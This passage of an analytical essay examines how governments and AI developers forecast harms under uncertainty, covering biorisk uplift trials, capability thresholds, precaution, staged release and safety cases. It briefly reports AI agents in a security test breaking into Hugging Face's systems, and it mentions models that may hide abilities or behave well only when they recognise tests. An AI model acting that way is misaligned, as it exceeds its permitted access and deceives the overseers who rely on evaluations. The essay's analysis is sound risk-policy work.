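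The comparison with the town's ambulance is not very convincing, because the town knows how the ambulance will kill and chose it anyway. Ordinary ambulances also kill pedestrians occasionally, and hardly anyone thinks towns should do without them. If this reply works, it removes from consideration the distant harms that are equally likely whichever option is chosen. It would not excuse the foreseeable deaths in a war, because people who live near the fighting can expect to be worse off.

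Another reply is that you have not done harm if other people's free choices come between your act and the injury. This would excuse too much, because someone who sells weapons to a brutal dictator shares responsibility for the murders that follow, even if the dictator could have bought the weapons elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether staying still avoids causing harm. If an earthquake throws you onto someone's chest and you stay there until they suffocate, you have done more than let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that, because of this, they are not certain their argument requires immobility, though they think anything it required instead would be nearly as unattractive.

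Their preferred solution is to spend one's life improving the very distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits are then large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms. They accept that this makes morality extremely demanding. It also makes morality depend on the least certain forecasts. In the example with two million deaths on each side, a government that gave 2 per cent more weight to deaths it caused would need an expected benefit of more than 40,000 lives, and one that gave them double weight would need more than two million. Estimating such a benefit from improving the distant future raises the same difficulty as Greaves's complex cases.

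### Outcomes nobody has conceived of

Greaves's example assumes that the government can at least list the arguments on each side. *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2025) examines decisions in which people have not thought of many possible outcomes, or have thought of them only vaguely. When Belgium's leaders decided to resist in 1914, they could not have considered how this might affect the development of nuclear weapons, because nobody had invented any.

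The stories about tyrants cancel out because we can describe them and so pair them. We can't assume the same of outcomes nobody has thought of, because nobody can check whether they are equally likely either way. DiGiovanni concludes that someone who cares impartially about all consequences will often have no basis for preferring one large plan to another. This is no reason to hold back, since doing nothing also has consequences that nobody has imagined.

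The historical record is some evidence against such a bleak conclusion. *Clues for Consequentialists*, a 2014 paper by Joanna Burch-Brown, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though most consequences of any single act remain unknown. Vaccination, for example, saved lives at first and seems to have kept doing good for two centuries in ways its inventors never imagined. But two centuries is short compared with the future DiGiovanni has in mind, and wars vary much more than vaccines do. A government could reasonably use such patterns to judge effects over decades, but not to predict what a war will do over millennia.

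### Letting foreseeable effects decide

When nothing suggests that distant effects favour either option, foreseeable effects should decide. When there are specific reasons on both sides, foreseeable effects can still decide if they are large enough. In the civil war example, the worst defensible estimate of the distant effects was 60,000 lives lost, so saving 20,000 was not enough to decide the question. If the intervention would save 100,000 people in its first five years, it would do more good than harm on every defensible estimate. This is Cowen's point about large benefits, but it requires the government to put a limit on the distant harm, and DiGiovanni would say that the government has no good basis for setting one.

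Another proposal has no such limit. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues explore having decision-makers set aside the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest. Most governments already do something close to this, but it is hard to justify if one thinks all consequences matter equally. It is easier to justify if a government has special duties to people it can identify, such as its own citizens and the civilians its troops might kill.

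The proposal is also easy to abuse, because a leader who wants a war can claim to be clueless about anything inconvenient. Before the invasion of Iraq, nobody could have said which children would be born because of it or what they would do, but critics had reasons to expect disorder. A government deciding whether to fight may set aside effects that nobody can predict, but it has to include the harms it has reason to expect, even if its estimate of them is rough.

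Ignorance of the distant future is a poor reason to drop the prudential criteria, because it limits the best forecasts as much as the worst, and the distant effects of holding back are as hard to foresee as those of fighting.

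## Predicting the harm done by releasing a more capable AI model

Even a company that ignores the distant future has to predict what people will do with its model over the next year or two. It can test the model before release, but the harm also depends on criminals, defenders and rival companies, none of whom the company controls.

### From abilities to harm

In Ziosi and colleagues' example, criminals use a new model to attack small firms with ransomware. To forecast the damage, the developer has to answer seven questions:

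1. What can the model do?
2. Who will get access to it, including people who steal it or get round its safeguards?
3. How much will it help them, compared with the tools they already have?
4. How many of them will try to do harm with it?
5. How many of those attempts will succeed?
6. What will defenders do, who may have the same model?
7. What would have happened if the company had not released it?

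Evaluations mostly answer the first question. The last one separates the total harm from the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ransomware costs small firms $40 million a year now and would cost them $80 million a year after the model's release. If a rival is about to release a similar model that would raise losses to $70 million anyway, only $10 million of the $40 million increase is marginal risk.

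Small differences between large numbers are hard to estimate. If each of the two forecasts, $80 million and $70 million, could be 10 per cent too high or too low, the marginal risk could be anywhere from −$5 million to $25 million, so the company can't be sure that the release does harm. An error that affects both forecasts equally matters less. If analysts have assumed that each attack costs twice as much as it does, the true marginal risk is $5 million instead of $10 million, which is still positive.

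Marginal risk can also mislead when several companies rely on it. Each of five developers might correctly say that its own release adds little harm, because the other four will release similar models. Together, the five releases still add $40 million in harm a year, which a regulator who examined each release separately would miss.

Nuclear engineers have traced chains like this for decades. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which analysts break an attack into steps, estimate how each step would go without AI, use test results to guess how much AI changes it, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have built nine models of cyberattacks this way. Ziosi and colleagues consider the field young compared with other industries, and warn that a single risk score can seem more precise than it is.

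### How the errors multiply

Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly deaths from misuse of a model by multiplying five numbers, and each could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares. The estimate as a whole is therefore uncertain by a factor of

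3^√5 ≈ 12.

If all five errors go the same way, the factor is

3⁵ = 243.

An estimate of 100 deaths a year would mean between 9 and 1,200 deaths in the first case and between 0.4 and 24,000 in the second.

Real forecasts probably fall between the two, because errors often have a common cause. If a model is more helpful than the analyst thinks, more people will try to misuse it and more of them will succeed. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of several stages and multiplied the chances together, as the blogger titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. He probably went wrong by treating the stages as independent, since a candidate who survives the early ones is likely to be strong in the later ones too. A developer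 could make the same mistake with six safeguards that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing. Multiplying those chances gives less than a 2 per cent chance that all six fail, but one skilled attacker may know how to defeat them all.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the chance that one person or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic. His model has six factors: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill. He compares the present with a future in which AI systems can coach people through the laboratory work and planning, and nobody has added new protections.

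In that future, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent range for the 14,000 estimate runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 16 in each direction. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis, and their median estimate was that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 8,000. They were commenting on Righetti's model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate estimates would have been.

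The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either total. Four of the six factors are the same in both scenarios, so errors in them largely cancel in the ratio. But a developer weighing the harm against the model's benefits needs the number of deaths, which is affected by errors in all six factors. Righetti also compares a world that has the capability with one that doesn't, which may overstate the risk added by any one company's release.

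### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that wrote fairly fluent text, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. By August two graduate students had published their own copy. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had warned that misuse was possible without saying how likely it was, so nobody can score the forecast, though people often cite the episode as a false alarm. The episode shows how quickly the answer to the seventh question can change a decision, because once the students' copy was available, withholding the original protected hardly anyone. It is weak evidence about later warnings because they concern much more capable models.

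### A test that models passed early

Forecasts about AI and biology are more precise, and researchers have been able to check some of them. Most early assessments were reassuring. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that publicly available large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to plan and carry out a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It added that information is only one part of an attack, since nobody is harmed until someone makes and releases a pathogen.

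The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters on how better AI models would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic killing over 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if a model could match the best of several expert teams at troubleshooting virology experiments. Most of those surveyed did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 could already do it when the researchers tested it in April 2025.

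The experts also thought that protections could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Forecasting the effects of a release therefore also requires forecasting how governments and other companies will respond.

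### A trial that surprised most forecasters

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, rather than just answer questions about it. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

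Five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did four in the AI group (5.2 per cent). The trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome, but it had too few successes to rule out a fairly large one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed.

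The other results were more favourable to the models. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

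Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had defined his dangerous scenario partly by a trial in which AI enables an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to make influenza virus. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is far below that. But if 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, about 17 per cent would succeed with it at the top of the confidence interval, an increase of just over 10 percentage points. The tasks were also easier than actually making the virus, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and let people do the steps separately.

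Novices do much better with AI on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the laboratory, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices with and without models rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

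Before the results came out, 77 people had predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts of how many participants would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
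| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest on both numbers, and the virologists did worst. But marginal risk depends on the difference between the two numbers. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, whereas the virologists expected it to raise the rate by only a third, which is closer to what happened. This shows that the best forecaster of the total may not be the best forecaster of the difference. It does not show that the virologists understood uplift better, because dividing one median by another is a crude measure and there were only 17 virologists.

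Experts thus expected models to pass the virology test later than they did, and were too quick to expect novices to benefit in the laboratory. A forecaster who made both mistakes might have estimated the harm reasonably well by luck.

The same forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. When they answered, a model had already matched the top virology team. Experts in the earlier survey had put the risk at 1.5 per cent if that happened. The groups and the wording differed, but the contrast suggests that people may react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one. A company that relies on conditional forecasts should ask again once the condition is met.

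Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the forecasters only roughly doubled their estimate, to 0.7 per cent. That is sensible because an outbreak depends on many steps, so five times as many capable people does not mean five times as many attacks.

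They also predicted that only 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. That may be too low, because it implies slow improvement over models that are now more than a year old, and forecasters have already underestimated the pace of improvement on the virology test. The trial also left out people with more training. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a list of lessons by a researcher who helped run the trial. He thinks studies of whether AI helps expert teams will be much harder to carry out.

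### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

The estimates for biology at least draw on experiments and past attacks. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have much less evidence behind them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

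Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to point to similar cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. But nothing like extinction by AI has happened, and they think the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species aren't useful comparisons. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will control it.

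That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The estimates depend even more on how the question is asked. titotal quotes a survey in which college graduates gave a median of 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. When researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million.

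Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions cannot show a government which of them is good at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a number below 1 per cent. If an event's real chance is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. But the two agree about 99 per cent of events, and the difference in their scores on the rest is tiny. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

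This is a strong argument against treating a small probability of extinction as a measurement. It is weaker against forecasts of more ordinary harm, such as a rise in ransomware, because people can check those within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see a role for forecasting how well models will do on tests and what economic effects they will have. Such forecasts are not always accurate, as the virology test showed, but people can check them against what happens.

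They also accept that forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a number nobody can justify is not such a reason. Under this distinction, a company deciding whether to release its own model is making a private decision. But if its forecast is wrong, much of the harm falls on people who had no say, and they could reasonably ask for a justification too. The exemption allows the company to use a poor forecast, but it does not show that the company may impose a serious risk on others because nobody can estimate that risk.

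Defenders of forecasting can reply that policy-makers who stop using numbers will still make estimates, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but readers may disagree about what counts as negligible, just as Kennedy misunderstood "a fair chance". Two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10 per cent can also say beforehand how much a major AI-enabled attack on a power grid would change their estimates. If the attack happens, others can check whether they make those changes. This makes the estimates easier to question, though it doesn't make them accurate.

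Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also thought that policies should do more good than harm whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. A second reader, commenting at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's former address, replied that restricting AI may have enormous downsides of its own.

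Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote, where they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. The argument for dropping the prudential criteria in war needed a similar assumption about the burden of proof. In both debates, unreliable forecasts favour one side only after someone has decided which option needs justifying. If a release needs justifying because it exposes other people to danger, the same uncertainty counts against it. A company that says it cannot predict the harm then also admits that it cannot show the release is safe.

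### Harm before release

All these forecasts are based on the assumption that the danger begins when a company lets other people use its model. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even an accurate forecast of what the public would do with OpenAI's models could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

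A decision at release therefore comes too late to prevent some of the harm. A developer also has to predict what a model will do during training, testing and internal use, when it knows least about the model. Testing usually makes a forecast more reliable, but in this case the testing itself caused harm.

### What carries over from war

The argument for giving forecasts of war less weight rests partly on their poor record, and forecasts of what people will do with AI have a similar one. The reply that an unreliable forecast can still be informative also applies to both. In the trial, all three groups of forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, so a developer has a reason to lower the next such forecast, though a single trial is not enough to tell by how much. A company that ignores its forecast of harm because such forecasts are poor should be equally doubtful about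 its forecast of benefits. For example, how much a new model will speed up medical research depends on a chain of events at least as long as the one leading to harm.

Ranking the criteria works less well for AI releases. When Braun ranks a war's prospects below its cause, he can still cite an observable reason to fight, such as an invasion. A company usually releases a model mainly for the good it expects the model to do and the money it expects to make, both of which are forecasts. If it set unreliable forecasts aside, it would have almost no basis for deciding.

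Developers also have an advantage over governments, because they can test a model before releasing it. They could even run a randomized trial like Hong and colleagues', which a government cannot do with a war. But METR points out that such a trial takes many weeks, and companies usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. Four new leading models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year to set up and run. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies use for each model are still a good guide.

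Releases also happen much more often than wars. A company can compare what it predicted for one model with what people did with it, and use Bayes' rule to correct its next forecast. This works well for frequent harms such as phishing, provided that victims report them, but badly for catastrophes. If each release had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would still have about a 60 per cent chance of making 50 releases without one. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk was much smaller, and the next model would be more capable than the 50 before it.

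Learning from a release is most useful if the company can still change its decision. METR thinks a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a few months if the model is still on the company's own servers and misuse is unlikely, because the company can tighten the safeguards after a trial. METR does not extend this to releases that nobody can roll back, such as published weights. A company therefore needs the results of a trial before it publishes a model's weights, whereas a government that starts a war can at least offer a ceasefire.

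## Release rules meant to need less forecasting

AI companies have several release rules that require less forecasting than a full estimate of the harm would. Most depend on something a company can observe, such as a model's behavior in tests. The company still has to make some predictions, often when it writes the rule, months before applying it to a particular model.

### Deciding by what a model can do

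*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold might rule out any release that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than one in a million, while a capability threshold might apply once a model can guide a novice through making a virus.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they limit what people actually care about. A company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow far more risk from one than the other without anyone noticing. Setting the limit beforehand also stops managers from seeing an estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable. Regulators in other industries already set risk thresholds. US aviation rules, for example,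 allow a failure that prevents a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

A company can't apply a risk threshold without estimating the risk. This is hard because there have been few AI incidents to learn from, and because companies know what their models can do but governments know more about who might attack. A company that knows which estimate would let it release a model also has a reason to produce that estimate. Tests of capability are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to set a risk threshold, use it to choose capability thresholds, and base release decisions mainly on those.

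They would still let risk estimates inform a decision without settling it. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or run more tests. They do not discuss war, but Johnson gives the prudential criteria a similar secondary role.

Lawmakers have since taken a similar approach. The European Union's 2025 code of practice asks developers to define levels of risk by what models can do, and lets them add risk estimates. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no minimum probability for that risk.

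### Where the level comes from

A company that uses a capability threshold doesn't have to predict on the day of release how many criminals will use the model and how many will succeed, but someone has to predict this earlier to set the threshold.

Suppose a company will accept at most 10 expected deaths a year from its model's help with biological attacks. Its analysts think 20 people a year will try to make a dangerous virus and each success will kill 10 people on average. A model that raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points would then add one success and 10 deaths a year, so the company sets its threshold at 5 points. If 60 people a year actually try, the same model adds 30 deaths, and the threshold should have been about 1.7 points. The company could measure its model's abilities perfectly and still allow three times as many deaths as it intended.

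Making the forecast early has advantages. The company has no launch date at stake, outsiders have time to criticise its assumptions, and one forecast can cover many models. But the threshold can become outdated if attackers multiply or defenders improve after it is set.

Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting these thresholds have focused mostly on whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and less on how likely that harm is. This avoids a difficult forecast, but it can make the threshold stricter than the danger warrants, because a possible attack may still be very unlikely.

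Even good forecasts would not settle how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British regulators have accepted a yearly probability of one in a million when companies transport dangerous substances. Swiss regulators have rejected a yearly probability of one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but probably not enough to explain why the Swiss reject a risk a thousand times smaller than one the British accept.

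### A threshold Anthropic met by expectation

Some capability thresholds involve forecasts even when a company applies them. Anthropic has such a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline rate. Part of that baseline is how fast Anthropic would expect its models to improve without much help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, because Anthropic's researchers have that help.

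In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it called a factor above two plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's staff read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold.

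METR later estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, so the factor could be above or below two. The people who knew the evidence best did not all agree. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, after METR's later findings, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it.

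On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic's policy allows this, and Zinner explains that it makes sense because test scores improve only after the research that produced the improvement, so a company that waited for proof would find out too late. To avoid acting late, Anthropic used a forecast in a rule that relies on measurement.

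Outsiders cannot check that forecast, so they have to rely on Anthropic's word. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much they will speed up research, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says, perhaps rightly, that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster.

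A mistaken announcement would do little damage, because meeting this threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. At that stage, the company plans to record important development work, use AI to watch for security threats, and test its models more thoroughly.

### When a company cannot rule out the danger

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that could browse the web and operate software. OpenAI rated it "High" for biology and chemistry, the level for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. Anthropic had taken much the same precaution two months earlier with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out a similar danger.

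This rule shifts the burden of proof. The company adds safeguards unless tests show that a model isn't dangerous, rather than waiting for tests to show that it is. It no longer has to establish that the danger is real, but it does have to predict whether the safeguards will work and decide how much doubt is acceptable. Bazargan's contingent pacifism shifts the burden in a similar way, but a government that follows it does not fight, whereas OpenAI still released its model.

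Tests can never reduce the doubt to zero. If a model gets through *n* independent tests without a dangerous result, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

3 / *n*.

Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and even then the model might fail once in 2,000 uses. A company that took "cannot rule out" literally would therefore have to rate every model as dangerous.

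Whether the precaution is worth taking depends on how much benefit it would lose if there were no danger. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent half of that harm, but would lose 2 units of benefit whether or not the model is dangerous, because they slow the product down and block some requests from legitimate scientists. They are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 4 per cent. Withholding the model would prevent all the harm but lose 40 units of benefit, so it is better than releasing the model without safeguards only if the chance of danger is above 40 per cent. A weak suspicion of danger can therefore justify safeguards without justifying a refusal to release.

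ChatGPT agent may not have posed the danger its safeguards were meant to prevent. In Hong and colleagues' small trial, leading models from the same summer gave novices no significant advantage on the core laboratory tasks. If the models really gave novices little help, the safeguards mainly inconvenienced biologists.

OpenAI's suspicions about GPT-6 Astra proved better founded. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended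 critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

OpenAI's rules for Critical models require safeguards during development, and call for halting further development until the company has specified good enough safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. If OpenAI had been wrong to suspect that Astra was Critical, it would have lost a few weeks' work on some projects. Risking that loss seems reasonable when the alternative is to treat a possibly Critical model as ordinary software.

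By late October OpenAI had also released GPT-6.1 Terra, another Critical model, to ChatGPT users on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. Terra cost developers half as much as its predecessor and kept the protections built for Astra. The release therefore relied on a forecast that those protections would withstand a very large number of users, some of whom would try to get round them. That forecast could be wrong even if OpenAI knew exactly what Terra can do.

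### The precautionary principle

The "cannot rule out" rule is one version of the precautionary principle. In its strongest form, the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this also forbids inaction, which can cause serious harm too. A regulator that keeps a new medicine off the market may let patients die whom the medicine would have saved, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful as a guide only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

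The objection applies to a model like Astra. The principle forbids releasing it, because criminals could use it to find flaws in hospital software, but also forbids withholding it, because the hospital's engineers could use it to find and repair the same flaws.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a usable version of the principle has to specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what to do about it. It must also be consistent, so it can't recommend a precaution that its own standard would rule out. Suppose the principle calls for precautions against any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of leading to catastrophe. Burning fossil fuels meets that standard because of climate change. A carbon tax would do some economic harm but doesn't meet it, so the principle recommends the tax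 without also forbidding it. If several precautions pass, Steel would choose the one with the fewest bad side effects.

This answers Sunstein when the two dangers are very unequal. Delaying a model for six weeks would normally pass Steel's test, because it is hard to see how the delay could lead to catastrophe. A long pause is a harder case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues against stopping or pausing AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. If their building it first could plausibly lead to catastrophe, a pause long enough to let them catch up fails the test.

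Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports slowing down instead, and in November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He thinks American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Six weeks is about a ninth to a quarter of that lead, but most of it if the true lead is two months. Steel's version doesn't need exact probabilities, but someone still has to judge which catastrophes are plausible, and that judgment can depend on a forecast like this one.

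### Releasing in stages

A company that releases a model to a small group first can watch what happens instead of predicting it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2. The method assumes that any harm will appear among the early users, that the company will notice it in time, and that it can then reverse the release.

The first assumption often fails for rare misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, but a release to 50 million people would include about 500. Choosing trustworthy people for the trial makes it safer but less informative. If a company first gives a hacking model to approved security firms, it will learn how the model fails and whether it follows instructions, but very little about what criminals would do with it.

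Some harm also takes longer to appear than any trial lasts. Koessler and colleagues point out that making a biological weapon may take several years, so a company that counts only harm within 12 months of release would miss harm from such a weapon. By the time that harm appeared, withdrawing the model would not take away what its users had learned.

Restricted release requires a forecast of whether defenders can repair their software in time. In spring 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* recounts. Keeping such a model from attackers gives defenders more time, but this helps only if they finish their repairs before a rival releases a similar model or somebody steals the original. By November, Anthropic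 said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, so defenders can evidently get a lot done in a few months. But few hospitals have engineers as skilled as Anthropic's, so a forecast based on Anthropic's progress would be much too optimistic for most hospitals.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case makes the developer's forecasts visible, because the developer has to break the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and support each one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer might use for AI: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

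The argument from inability needs the least forecasting. If a model can't write working malware even when experts try hard to make it, the company hardly needs to know how many criminals will ask. But developers can't keep using this argument as models improve, and the other three arguments all rely on predictions about how the model or its safeguards will behave outside the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims in the section on misalignment, which covers models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that Anthropic has thought of the threats that matter. Critics can accept some of the numbered claims and dispute others, which is much harder to do with a general assurance of safety.

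But Anthropic states many of the claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which creates the same kind of problem that Kennedy had with "a fair chance". Anthropic says that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one kind of catastrophic harm. One reader might take that to mean 80 per cent and another 60 per cent, and the second would then think failure twice as likely as the first does. Anthropic also admits that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind won't show whether it does.

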